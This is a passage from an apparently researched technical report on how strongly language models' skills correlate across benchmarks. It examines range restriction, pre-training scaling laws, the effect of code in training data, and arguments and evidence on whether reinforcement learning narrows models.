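where r is the correlation and e is unrelated scatter with variance 1 − r². Now take new models whose scores on x have a standard deviation of only u. The covariance of x and y becomes ru², and the variance of y becomes r²u² + 1 − r². Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the new correlation:

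r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

With r = 0.9 and u = 0.3,

r′ = 0.27 / √(0.19 + 0.0729) ≈ 0.53.

The correlation has dropped from 0.9 to 0.53, although the line and the scatter around it have not changed. With four tests, that drop lowers the first component's share from 92.5% to 65%. A narrower spread of scores can therefore produce almost exactly the published fall from 92% to 64%.

Hunter, Schmidt and Le (2006), in *Implications of Direct and Indirect Range Restriction for Meta-Analysis Methods and Findings*, give an equivalent formula for direct restriction, where selection works on the test score itself. They argue that restriction is usually indirect, meaning that selection works on something correlated with the score, and that the standard correction is then too small. Comparisons of language models probably resemble the indirect case, since the newest models are alike in general ability,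 not just in their score on one test. If a single factor produces the correlation of 0.9, and its spread shrinks to 0.3 of the old value, the correlation falls to

(0.9 × 0.09) / (0.9 × 0.09 + 0.1) ≈ 0.45,

which is close to the 0.43 in Krakauer's latest group.

The spread of scores could narrow because competing laboratories reach similar levels at similar times, or because the tests become saturated. A test is saturated when every leading model gets nearly all the questions right, so their scores can't differ by much. The average score on Krakauer's five tests rose from 59% in the 2023–24 group to 80% in the next. By the direct formula, halving the spread would lower a correlation of 0.90 to about 0.72, roughly the drop he observed between those two periods.

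Saturation also makes noise a larger part of the differences that remain between models. HumanEval has 164 problems, so a score of 95% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, and two models at 94% and 96% may be equally good. Krakauer found a correlation of 0.04 between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and took it to mean that writing code and hard general knowledge are nearly independent. MMLU-Pro did not exist when the early models came out, so the comparison mostly covers later ones. Many of these were near the top of HumanEval, which alone may explain the low correlation.

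An analyst who knows both spreads can reverse the formula. The R function *rangeCorrection*, from the Personality Project, does this under the name "Thorndike Case 2" and would turn the 0.53 above back into 0.9. The correction works when models are similar but works poorly when tests are saturated, because the relation between two scores is no longer a straight line near the ceiling. Epoch AI uses rank correlations partly for this reason, though ranks don't help when the order is due to noise.

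### Why a long time span raises them

Pooling models released years apart produces the opposite error. For example, coding and writing might be uncorrelated within each of two equally large generations of models, while the newer generation scores four within-generation standard deviations higher on both. Measured in those units, each skill has a variance of 1 within generations and 4 between them, so the correlation across all models is 4/5, or 0.8.

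Epoch AI warns of this effect in its own correlations. Its data on METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks a model can complete, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. This long span tends to raise their correlations with other tests that cover many years. Fiction.liveBench, a test on long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, a period short enough that tests can rank some models differently. Epoch AI adds that the time span helps explain the high correlations for METR's horizons and FrontierMath, on which current models do differ.

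To remove the effect of release date, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analyzed only each model's distance from the line. Date alone explained between 47% (GSM8K) and 72% (GPQA Diamond) of the variance in scores. After this adjustment, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77% on five tests with 19 models, and from 93% to 81% on four tests with 22 models. All the correlations remained positive, averaging 0.71 on the five tests. Models that scored above the trend line on one test usually did so on the others too, which is good evidence for a general factor beyond the effect of release date.

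The 77% share in the detrended sample equals the share within the April to September 2024 group, and Krakauer concludes that the general factor has weakened to that level across the field. However, the detrended sample also includes models from the period for which he reports 92%, so its 77% is an average over the whole period and doesn't show the current state.

He also argues that release dates cannot explain the drop from 92% to 77%, because there is hardly any trend within a six-month period. But the earlier period lasted 13 months. MATH scores in his data rose by 34 points a year on average, so the trend alone would separate the oldest and newest models by about 37 points in the earlier period and about 17 in the later one. Some of the drop may only reflect the shorter period.

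### Reasoning and non-reasoning models side by side

Comparing reasoning and non-reasoning models released in the same months would avoid much of this problem. No one appears to have published such a comparison, but several recent analyses come close.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores up to May 2026 for 84 models, including 51 reasoning models and 31 non-reasoning models, on 133 benchmarks. The first component explained 90.4% of the variance among the 42 models that shared four benchmarks, and 78.2% among the 11 models that shared seven. A dominant general component therefore still appears in data that includes many reasoning models. However, the sample ranges from Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, to GPT-5.5, and such a wide range would produce a high share even if the leading models had diverged.

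Their prediction test is more informative. For each of 27 models, from the time of DeepSeek R1 to GPT-5.1, Zeng and Papailiopoulos fitted their method only to older models, revealed a few of the new model's scores and predicted the rest. With five scores revealed, the median error was 4.83 points. If reasoning models had not followed the old pattern, the errors should have been large. However, the median somewhat understates the error, because the revealed scores count as predictions with zero error. The test also became easier once the older models included reasoning models. Most of the available scores are for mathematics, code, agentic tasks and knowledge, so the result is little evidence about writing or persuasion.

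Haznitrama and colleagues compared the same four models with reasoning on and off, using text versions of Raven's matrices. The models did better without reasoning on multiple-choice questions, while results were mixed on free-form answers and on images. This is direct evidence that reasoning does not help equally everywhere, but it concerns only reasoning at the time of use. Switching reasoning off does not undo the changes RL had already made to the models' weights.

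On Epoch AI's general index, the ECI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Reasoning models have therefore pulled ahead overall, but it is harder to tell from a single index whether they improved evenly across skills. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to verify, and it has few long-running benchmarks outside programming and mathematics to check this.

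The choice of test can change how strong the general factor appears, even when the models stay the same. In *PetriBench* (2026), which tests reasoning about systems that change from step to step, the first component explains less of the variance at higher levels of difficulty. Developers replace easy tests with harder ones as models improve, so successive studies using current benchmarks could show a weakening general factor even if the way models develop had not changed.

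A low percentage may also measure something other than the strength of a general factor. *GENSTRAT* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 38% of the variance in the results of 12 models across 50 strategic games. But it first standardised each model's results across the games, which removes the differences in overall level that a general factor depends on. Its factor describes which games most favour the stronger models, so the 38% cannot be compared with Krakauer's 64%.

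### Evidence that would show a real loosening

A convincing study would need far more models. It would need about 56 independent models in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in one correlation from 0.90 to 0.73 at the 5% significance level. Averaging over many pairs of tests would reduce that number, but not in proportion to the number of pairs, because the same models supply the scores for every pair. Variants of one model would add less information than the same number of independent models.

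The two groups should come from the same months and cover a similar range of general ability, and the tests should leave the best models room to improve. Some tests should cover open-ended tasks such as writing, where the prediction that models become narrower differs most clearly from the alternative. Tests of mathematics and code alone could miss a change, because scores on the two could stay closely correlated with each other while becoming less correlated with other skills.

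It would also help to report the scatter around the regression line alongside the correlation. In the formula for direct range restriction, this scatter does not depend on u. For example, if writing scores have a standard deviation of 15 points among older models and correlate at 0.9 with coding scores, new models will typically miss the line by about √(1 − 0.81) × 15 ≈ 6.5 points, whether their coding scores are far apart or close together. If the new models miss by much more, or nearly all fall below the line as model D did in the invented example, the old relation between coding and writing no longer holds for them.

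## Studies of pre-training: why predicting text improves many skills together

In the invented example, coding and writing rose together across models A, B and C because each came from a larger pre-training run than the last. Real base models show much the same pattern, mainly because pre-training minimises one loss over text on every subject. But two skills can also be correlated because a model learns both from the same corpus, or because features it learns from code help it with prose. Getting better at code makes a model better at writing only in that last case.

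### One loss for every subject

The cross-entropy loss averages over all the tokens in the training text. If a share w_d of the tokens comes from domain d (code, fiction, dialogue and so on), the loss per token is

L = Σ_d w_d L_d,

where L_d is the loss on that domain. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, likewise describe the loss on a general text corpus as a weighted combination of everything the model should learn. Each training step adjusts a single set of weights to lower this sum.

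How low each L_d can go depends on the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D. Researchers often fit the overall loss with a sum of two power laws and a constant. Written for one domain, the formula is

L_d = a_d / N^(α_d) + b_d / D^(β_d) + e_d.

The constant e_d is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because some text is unpredictable, such as a novelist's choice of surname. The other constants are positive, so with a fixed mixture of text, more parameters or more data lower the loss in every domain. Scaling up a model to improve its coding therefore also improves its predictions of courtroom arguments and romance novels.

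The gains need not be equal, since the constants differ between domains. If the mixture changes, the average loss can fall even though the model gets worse in one domain. Suppose a model trains on 80% prose and 20% code and ends with losses of 2.5 and 1.0, an average of 2.2. If it trained on equal shares instead, the code loss might fall to 0.9 and the prose loss rise to 2.6. The average would drop to 1.75, but only because code is easier to predict and now makes up more of the text.

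Two models with the same loss can also differ in particular skills. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick and Saratchandran (2026) gave small models a short initial phase of training on abstract, algorithmically generated data, in some cases only 1% of all training tokens. These models predicted ordinary text about as well as others, but scored up to 3.9 points higher on MuSiQue, a test of questions that require a chain of facts. They showed no consistent gain on questions that combine or compare independent facts. Mixing the abstract data into the ordinary text helped far less, and using it after pre-training did not help.

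### How much scale explains

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto studied 77 base models from 21 families. Models in a family share a training recipe but differ in size, such as the Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The researchers ran a principal component analysis (PCA) on the models' scores from standard benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and multilingual ability. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance in scores, and the first three about 97%.

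The first component was a weighted average of all the benchmarks. The second emphasised mathematics and code, and the third emphasised mostly programming. The sample included model families trained specifically on code, such as StarCoder, which probably helps explain why the smaller components separated programming from the rest.

Write S for a model's values on the three components. Within a family f, Ruan and colleagues found that

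S ≈ θ_f log C + ν_f,

where C is the training compute, roughly 6ND arithmetic operations. Each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount to a capability. The slope θ_f measures how efficiently the family turns compute into capability, and ν_f sets its starting level. For the first component, the line explained over 90% of the variance within each family, including StarCoder and the multilingual BLOOM.

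If the line were exact, any two skills that improve with compute would have a correlation of 1 within a family, because both would be straight-line functions of log C. That would be true even if the network used entirely separate parts for coding and for writing.

Ruan and colleagues then used S to predict scores on harder tasks. They fitted an S-shaped curve like the ECI's to weaker models, with a separate weight for each component, and extended it to stronger ones. In the main test, they fitted the curve to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B and predicted the scores of the other 30. The tasks included unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, on which earlier researchers had reported sudden jumps in ability. The predictions were much more accurate than those based on compute alone, because model families differ in how efficiently they use compute.

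The method also predicted how well models would do as agents, relying heavily on their programming scores. That test had only three held-out data points: GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark, and GPT-4 on another.

Ruan and colleagues published their fitted curves in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. Publishing the curves first avoided the risk of fitting the method to known results, and the predictions held up. Kearns, reviewing this work, also reports that observational scaling laws predict better than laws based on compute or parameter counts.

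Other researchers have since extended the approach. *Sloth* (2024) models latent skills as a function of computing resources, which lets it predict results for a new model family from very little data. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that skill-specific patterns, which vary between benchmarks and families, describe scaling better than a single aggregate law. General ability rises with scale, but a model's relative strengths can also change.

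### Knowledge and code scale differently

For a given compute budget, a developer can train a large model on fewer tokens or a smaller one on more. In the formula for L_d, the loss is lowest when

α_d a_d / N^(α_d) = β_d b_d / D^(β_d).

If a domain has a larger a_d and the other constants are unchanged, the best model for it therefore has more parameters and is trained on fewer tokens. One model size would be best for every skill only if these constants happened to give the same best size for each.

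Roberts and colleagues trained models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets and measured the loss on the correct answers to 19 sets of questions and coding tasks. The power-law formula fitted these results poorly, so they fitted a separate curve at each budget. For the same compute, performance on knowledge questions benefited more from extra parameters, while performance on code benefited more from extra data.

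The training text was 58% factual documents and 20% code. This imbalance might have caused the difference, so the researchers varied both shares and retrained at the smallest budget. A larger share of relevant text made bigger models preferable for either skill, but at equal shares knowledge still needed more parameters than code. The researchers suggest that facts are harder to compress. A rule of Python syntax applies to millions of lines, whereas a model has to store each birthday separately.

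If two models are trained with the same compute on the same corpus, the larger one, trained on fewer tokens, will therefore tend to be relatively better at trivia, and the smaller one relatively better at code. The experiment used code as a stand-in for reasoning in general, so other kinds of reasoning may behave differently.

The mixture of training text also had a large effect. Raising the share of code lowered the loss on code by more than moving up to the next compute budget did. But as code replaced factual text, the loss on ordinary web pages rose steadily. If web pages are a reasonable stand-in for prose, the change that improved the models on code made them worse at predicting prose.

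### What code does for other skills

To find out whether features learned from code help elsewhere, researchers have to change the amount of code and hold the rest of training constant. *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023) compared models of the same size trained with and without code. The model trained on code did better on most reasoning tasks, including many unrelated to programming. However, Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen point out in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) that the model trained on code also had more training data, about 42 billion tokens compared with about 26.5 billion.

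In *To Code, or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) trained six models of 470 million parameters, each on the same total of 200 billion tokens, and varied the share of code from 0% to 100%. The changes below are relative to the model trained without code.

| Share of code | Reasoning in natural language | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | +3.4% | −3.4% |
| 75% | Gain roughly maintained | −31% |
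| 100% | −18.3% | −86% |

Coding scores rose linearly with the share of code in the training data. Knowledge fell because code, which contains few facts about the world, replaced text token for token.

A second experiment is stronger evidence for shared features. One model was trained on 200 billion tokens of code, then on 200 billion tokens of text with a little code mixed in. Another was trained on 400 billion tokens of text. The first did 8.8% better on reasoning in natural language, although it was trained on less than half as much text. Something it learned from code must have helped with these tasks, or at least helped more than the extra text would have.

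*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) provides similar evidence. It estimates which training documents most influenced the answers of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Wikipedia mattered more for factual questions. For reasoning questions, code was heavily over-represented at both the top and the bottom of the influence ranking, so its influence was not always helpful.

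Petty and colleagues separated the benefit of adding code from the harm of removing text. In one set of experiments, they replaced text with code while keeping the total at 132 billion tokens. In the other, they trained every model on the same 132 billion tokens of text and added code to that. The models had 374 million parameters, and the researchers trained each version five times from different random starting points.

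More code helped the models translate sentences into logical formulas, even when the sentences combined familiar phrases in new ways. It also helped with multiple-choice arithmetic, although the benefit peaked at 40–50% code when the total amount of training data was fixed. Learning to balance brackets doesn't seem to explain the better translations, because the share of formulas with balanced brackets barely changed.

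Performance fell on tasks that depend on language or general knowledge, such as turning active sentences into passive ones, finding the shared meaning in a group of words and working out what a speaker implies. The models got worse at turning active sentences into passive ones even when they had seen just as much text as before, so training on code can apparently interfere with what a model learns from prose.

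In the fixed-total experiments, more code did not significantly change average performance on multiple-choice questions across the wider BigBench collection. It significantly widened the spread of effects between tasks (p = 0.0002) and raised the upper quartile. Petty and colleagues conclude that code helps on balance, but the wider spread shows that performance became less even across tasks.

### Programs or explanations

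Pages that mix code with prose may account for part of the benefit attributed to code. Programming forums and notebooks place code beside an explanation of what it does, and researchers have often counted such pages as code. In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) sorted a corpus of 10 trillion tokens into finer categories. They kept the mixed pages and replaced only the standalone programs with more text from the other categories.

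The model trained with standalone programs was much better at programming but scored 14.38% lower on average in mathematics. The difference was negligible on GSM8K's word problems but 22.64% on MATH's competition problems. The model also scored about 2% lower on two tests of common sense. The same pattern appeared in models of several sizes and designs.

Training on programs harms mathematical performance less than these figures suggest. The model without programs trained on more of everything else, including mathematics, so part of its advantage comes from that extra training. The experiment measures the effect of using tokens for programs instead of the rest of the corpus, which is the choice a developer faces when the total number of training tokens is fixed.

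Transfer from mathematics to code depended on the task. Including mathematical text raised scores by 37.11% on CodeForces, a test of competitive programming, but lowered them by 17.30% on CruxEval, which tests reasoning about code. A gain on one coding test can therefore be a poor guide to performance on others.

Zhao and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to distinguish code from other text and used it to find mathematical documents structured like code. These had more explicit steps and more symbols than ordinary mathematical text. When such documents replaced part of the mathematical text, mathematics scores rose by 17.56% on average, while programming scores fell by only about 1%. The selected documents were also much longer, so structure may not be the only cause.

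Aryabumi and colleagues' results partly support this explanation. In models trained only on code, replacing 15% of the code with forum threads, notebooks and similar material improved natural-language reasoning by 6.3%. But replacing 10% with synthetic Python problems improved it by 9%, so high-quality code may help too.

### Holding scale constant

If scale produces most of the correlation between skills, the correlation should be much weaker among models of equal size that differ only in their training text. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) trained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on each of nine mixtures of web pages, code and curated sources, then correlated benchmark scores across the mixtures at each size.

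Even benchmarks meant to measure the same kind of skill often moved in opposite directions. The average correlation was negative at both model sizes among tests of common sense and among tests of word and sentence meaning. Among four science tests it was positive, at 0.24 for the small models and 0.50 for the larger ones. Nine mixtures are too few to estimate any single correlation well, and scores may differ so little between mixtures that noise hides a real connection. Still, these correlations are much lower than the strongly positive ones found among models of many sizes.

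Fan and colleagues interpret the change with size as a shift from competition between skills to mutual benefit. That fits the idea that a network with more parameters has room for more skills, but results from two small model sizes can't establish a trend. Results from small models can even reverse in larger ones. Compared with training on a standard web corpus, training on web pages filtered for educational value raised accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another by 5.0 percentage points in the small models and lowered it by 4.4 points in the larger ones.

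Some skills depend directly on what text the developer included in the training data. Models call outside tools by writing short structured commands full of braces, colons and quoted names. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) argues that small models trained mainly on code produce this format readily because the same sequences are common in source code and rare in prose. A model trained mostly on prose starts with a low probability for each token of the command.

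### From coding to writing

There is little direct evidence about how code in pre-training affects writing. Aryabumi and colleagues had a language model compare answers to 200 open-ended prompts. Their best recipe for natural language, which included code throughout, won 37.7% of comparisons against a text-only model and lost 33.7%. That is about 75 wins to 67, a smaller gap than the difference of around 12 that chance alone would produce in either direction. The prompts were also mostly general requests, so they provide little evidence about fiction or long essays. The result doesn't suggest that a moderate amount of code harms writing, but it is only weak evidence that code improves it.

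The rest of the evidence suggests that whether a stronger coder is also a better writer depends on how it became a stronger coder. In Aryabumi and colleagues' experiments, increasing parameters from 470 million to 2.8 billion nearly tripled scores for both code and world knowledge, while raising the share of code in the training data from nothing to 25% changed knowledge and reasoning by only 3.4% each. Developers also vary that share over a limited range, usually 10–30% according to Zhao and colleagues. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025), which pools results from existing models, finds that 15–25% is best for reasoning in natural language. Models differ far more in scale, so among those that have only had pre-training, the stronger coder will usually be the better writer as well.

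That inference is weaker when two models were trained with similar amounts of compute. If one codes better because its developer trained it on more code, it may write no better than the other, and with enough code it will probably write worse.

None of these controlled experiments tested negotiation. Novels, forums and published correspondence contain a lot of bargaining, so the shared loss gives some reason to expect larger pre-training runs to improve it. But a model can get better at predicting the text of a negotiation without improving as much at winning one.

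## Theoretical arguments: why reinforcement learning might or might not narrow a model

Pre-training improves many skills together largely because its loss covers text on every subject. RL on code lacks this breadth, since the reward depends only on whether the program works. Researchers disagree about how this affects a model's other skills, and they sometimes mean different things by "narrow".

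### Three meanings of "narrow"

In the invented example, RL on code raised model C's coding score from 80 to 95 but left its writing score at 75, about 11 points below the line through models A, B and C. This is one of three ways writing could fall below the line.

| Effect on writing | Example score | Relation between coding and writing as RL on code continues |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | 70 | Negative |
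| Stays flat | 75 | None |
| Rises more slowly | 80 | Positive, with a gentler slope |

If writing improves more slowly under reinforcement learning, a model that gets better at coding still gets better at writing, and an analyst who predicts writing scores from coding scores only needs to fit a new line. If writing gets worse, the old line wrongly predicts that it will improve.

### Ord's information argument

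Toby Ord, the Oxford researcher who expects RL to produce specialists, made his argument in September 2025, in an essay that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also published. It rests on how little information RL supplies, which he measures in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A token to which the model gave probability p carries

−log₂ p bits,

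which is the pre-training loss for that token in different units. A model that knows nothing and has to choose among 100,000 tokens gets about 16 bits from learning which one came next. Once it knows how common each token is, the figure drops to about 11. Late in pre-training the context makes most tokens fairly predictable, and Ord estimates that about 3 bits remain, as if the model were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

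He checks this against GPT-4, which he estimates has roughly 10¹² parameters, or 3 × 10¹³ bits of storage, and was trained on about 10¹³ tokens. That is 3 bits of storage per token. The match suggests that the model had room for this much information, though not that it learned all of it.

In pass-or-fail RL, the model writes a whole answer before it receives any signal. An episode (one complete attempt at a task) then yields at most 1 bit. DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens for each problem from AIME, a mathematics competition, and its May 2025 version used about 23,000. Ord takes 10,000 tokens as a round figure for early reasoning models, so

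1 bit / 10,000 tokens = 0.0001 bits per token, and 3 / 0.0001 = 30,000.

Late pre-training therefore offers about 30,000 times as much information per token as reinforcement learning. Ord guesses that an episode takes around a million tokens for agents. Reinforcement learning would then provide a millionth of a bit per token, and the ratio would be 3,000,000.

Even 1 bit is a best case. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average information in the result is

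H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

An episode's pass-or-fail result provides an average of 1 bit of information at a success rate of 50%, 0.47 bits at 90%, and 0.08 bits at either 99% or 1%, because a predictable result is less informative. A developer trying to raise a model's success rate from 99% to 99.9% therefore gets little information from each episode. Pre-training on 10,000 tokens provides 30,000 times as much information as an episode of the same length at 50% success, and about 370,000 times as much at 99%.

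### From little information to little breadth

RL has nevertheless produced models that solve Olympiad mathematics problems and do substantial software engineering. Ord's best guess is that RL's gains are deep but narrow. For every subject the developers had in mind during pre-training, the model also learned thousands of others, such as fashion advice and Ming dynasty politics. Each new GPT model up to GPT-4 therefore had abilities that surprised its makers. Ord expects fewer such surprises as RL grows, because its big wins have come on the topics that laboratories chose to train, though he calls this "my hypothesis". In terms of the table, this hypothesis predicts that untrained skills rise more slowly, or hardly at all.

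His precedents are DeepMind's game-playing systems. DeepMind had hoped that an agent trained on one Atari game would use what it learned in others, but training on one game usually impeded learning another. The result was a general method for building specialised agents, such as a Go agent that could not have played noughts and crosses.

Unlike language models, these agents typically started RL from random weights, so RL had to teach them everything, including how to interpret the screen or the board. The Go agent had no other skills to lose, so its narrowness is evidence that RL on one task doesn't create breadth, but not that RL destroys existing breadth. The interference between Atari games is more worrying because the agent was supposed to learn more than one game, but those networks had no broad pre-training that could have helped with both.

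Conclusions about breadth also don't follow from the amount of information in the training signal, because bits per token measure how much a model can learn, while breadth depends on what the training covers. For example, supervised fine-tuning only on tax returns would give the model a signal at every token but could still make it a specialist. Sparse rewards spread over a thousand occupations could improve it at all of them.

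If each skill requires separate information, the amount of information in training limits how many skills a model can learn. An RL run of 10 million pass-or-fail episodes supplies at most 10 million bits, or a little over a megabyte, while pre-training on 10¹³ tokens at 3 bits each supplies up to about 4 terabytes. A megabyte is too small to hold thousands of new skills and the facts they depend on. It could hold adjustments that help the model use what it already knows, which might be useful in many fields at once.

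### How much the bit count matters

Ord notes that his figures are ceilings, and a model may learn less than the ceiling in either kind of training. Some of the 3 bits per token are also loss that no model could remove. But this alone can't reverse the ratio, because a model would have to learn only one part in 30,000 of the information available in pre-training to fall to the ceiling for RL on short episodes.

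Partial rewards narrow the gap in information per token between reinforcement learning and pre-training. The simulated PowerPoint described earlier came with a marking scheme, and a scheme with 20 independent yes-or-no items could supply up to 20 bits per episode instead of one. Over a 10,000-token episode, that is at most 0.002 bits per token, still 1,500 times less than in late pre-training. Ord notes that a reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, but he doubts a model could extract more than a few useful ones.

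A more serious objection is that a bit of information about success may be far more useful than a bit about a random token. The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), which its author labels speculative, notes that RL often produces strong gains within ten training steps, which pre-training can hardly ever do. It attributes this to the signal-to-noise ratio. Most of what pre-training teaches is unrelated to any particular task and so is mostly noise for that task, while the reward in RL concerns only the task being trained.

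The post also argues that the density of the loss can't be what matters, because supervised fine-tuning on a model's own successful answers computes a loss at every token yet works less well than RL. This evidence is weaker than it looks. Since the model wrote those answers itself, the only new information in them is which ones were correct, and RL uses that information too.

If the signal-to-noise argument is right, RL is not inefficient, but it may still be narrow. According to the post, RL greatly improves the rewarded task and leaves other skills flat or slightly worse, because the developers' objective covers only a few tasks. The post compares this with the end of pre-training, when developers reduce the size of each update and the model quickly gets a little better at everything, except that RL concentrates a similar refinement on one kind of task. Ord and the post make similar predictions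 for different reasons. Ord attributes the narrowness to a shortage of information, which is hard to avoid on long tasks, while the post attributes it to the choice of tasks, which developers can widen.

Another dispute concerns how quickly RL improves a skill as developers spend more on it. In *How Well Does RL Scale*, Ord estimates from OpenAI's charts that 10,000 times more RL compute gives the same improvement as letting a model use 100 times more compute when it answers. He says that these poor returns fit the low information content of RL. But a constant inefficiency would not produce them. Suppose a score rises with compute C as

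score = a + b log₁₀ C.

If RL needs 10,000 times as much compute for the same effect, the score becomes a − 4b + b log₁₀ C. This is 4b points lower, but each tenfold increase in compute still adds b points. The slope falls only if the inefficiency grows during training, which can happen when episodes get longer. If episode length increases in proportion to the number of episodes completed, total compute grows with the square of that number. A hundredfold increase in compute then allows only ten times as many episodes, which would halve the slope.

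The measurements are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that Ord read his slopes from a few points on charts with no numbers on the horizontal axis. It cites a study in which one RL method had more than twice the slope of another on comparable benchmarks, though with much less compute than OpenAI used.

### Whether RL adds abilities or makes them more reliable

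A few bits could go a long way if the model can already do the task some of the time. RL would then mainly raise the success rate of methods that pre-training had already taught. Researchers test this idea with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

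1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a base model solves one problem in 5% of attempts and another in 1%. Its average success rate on a single attempt, pass@1, is 3%. With 256 attempts, it will almost certainly solve the first problem and has a 92% chance of solving the second, so its pass@256 is 96%. If RL raises the first success rate to 60% and lowers the second to 0.01%, pass@1 rises to 30%, but pass@256 falls to about 51%. The model is then much more useful to someone who asks once, although it can solve fewer kinds of problems.

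Real models show a milder version of this pattern. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base or instruction-tuned models with versions trained with RLVR on mathematics, code or visual problems. The RL versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. In one experiment, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

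| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose by 16.4 points on the training problems but by only 3.2 points on the test problems. Most of this later improvement did not carry over even to other problems of the same kind.

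Lucky guesses could inflate pass@k in mathematics, where a wrong argument sometimes ends in the right number. Yue and colleagues therefore read the successful solutions to the hardest problems in an easier test set. The base model had solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 it had produced at least one sound argument. Guessing is nearly impossible in programming, where an answer must pass all the tests, and the pattern there was similar. In one range of coding problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RL version solved 20. The starting model also solved 19 of those 20.

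Smaller studies reach similar conclusions. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level word problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. Much of the benefit of short RL runs came from better formatting, while sustained training added a modest improvement in reasoning. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) attributes the gains to changes in the model's final choice of output rather than to new internal representations of arithmetic errors.

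Longer or more varied training may expand the range of problems a model can solve. Liu, Diao and colleagues argued this in *ProRL* (2025), using a recipe with more steps, a wide range of tasks and periodic resets of the reference model. According to the summary of their results in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the range kept expanding on some difficult coding tasks and some unfamiliar ones, but stopped expanding on others. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of lessons from an engineering project, reports no such expansion with a standard recipe. After 64 attempts per problem, the base model had solved 20 of 30 problems and the RL version 19. The team cancelled a longer run because of this result, but it had tested only 30 problems and had not tried the ProRL recipe.

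A model can also gain new abilities while its pass@256 falls. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems during training and found that some became solvable within 256 attempts, while a growing number stopped being solvable. Most updates were on problems the model could already solve, so they could only make it more consistent. Restricting updates to the hardest group of problems raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) similarly reports that learning hard problems expands what the model can solve but makes it forget easy ones.

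Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts solving a problem as a new ability only if the base model could not solve it in any number of attempts. Language models give every token some probability, so almost nothing a model could write would count as new under that definition. A base model that solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts has about a 0.3% chance of solving it in 256 attempts (pass@256). If RL raised its success rate to 50%, users would call that a new ability, but it would not count as one under this definition.

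Pass@k measures narrowing within the trained skill, not a decline in other skills. But if RL on code mostly makes existing coding methods more reliable, the simplest prediction is that writing ability stays the same. Pre-training would still determine what a model can do at all, while RL would determine which of those things it does reliably. Skills could then remain closely correlated across models when each model gets hundreds of attempts at a problem, even as the correlation weakened for single attempts. Nearly all published benchmark scores allow only one or a few attempts.

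RL has nothing to reinforce on a task where the model never succeeds. Developers therefore add "mid-training", a stage of next-token prediction on text that resembles the tasks they plan to use in RL. The blog post on information describes it as a way to reach a reasonable success rate first. Because developers choose the text to suit those tasks, a model can start to specialise before RL begins, even though every token supplies a signal.

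### Why RL may leave other skills intact

Training a neural network on a new task can make it lose old skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Reinforcement learning (RL) seems to cause less of it than supervised fine-tuning. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used each method to train a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions or software tool use. They then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks, including common sense, general knowledge and programming. They tried dozens of training settings for each method and compared the best trade-offs between new and old skills. As the model improved at the new task, its scores on the old benchmarks stayed nearly unchanged with RL but dropped substantially with supervised fine-tuning, most of all after training on mathematics.

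The explanation lies in where the answers come from. RL is "on-policy", meaning that the model learns from answers it has just produced, all of which it already considered fairly likely. Supervised fine-tuning may push it towards answers it would hardly ever have written. In the simplest case, training discards the wrong answers and keeps the correct ones in their old proportions. If a share p of the answers was correct, every correct answer becomes 1/p times as likely, and the model's distribution has moved by a KL divergence of

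log₂(1/p) bits.

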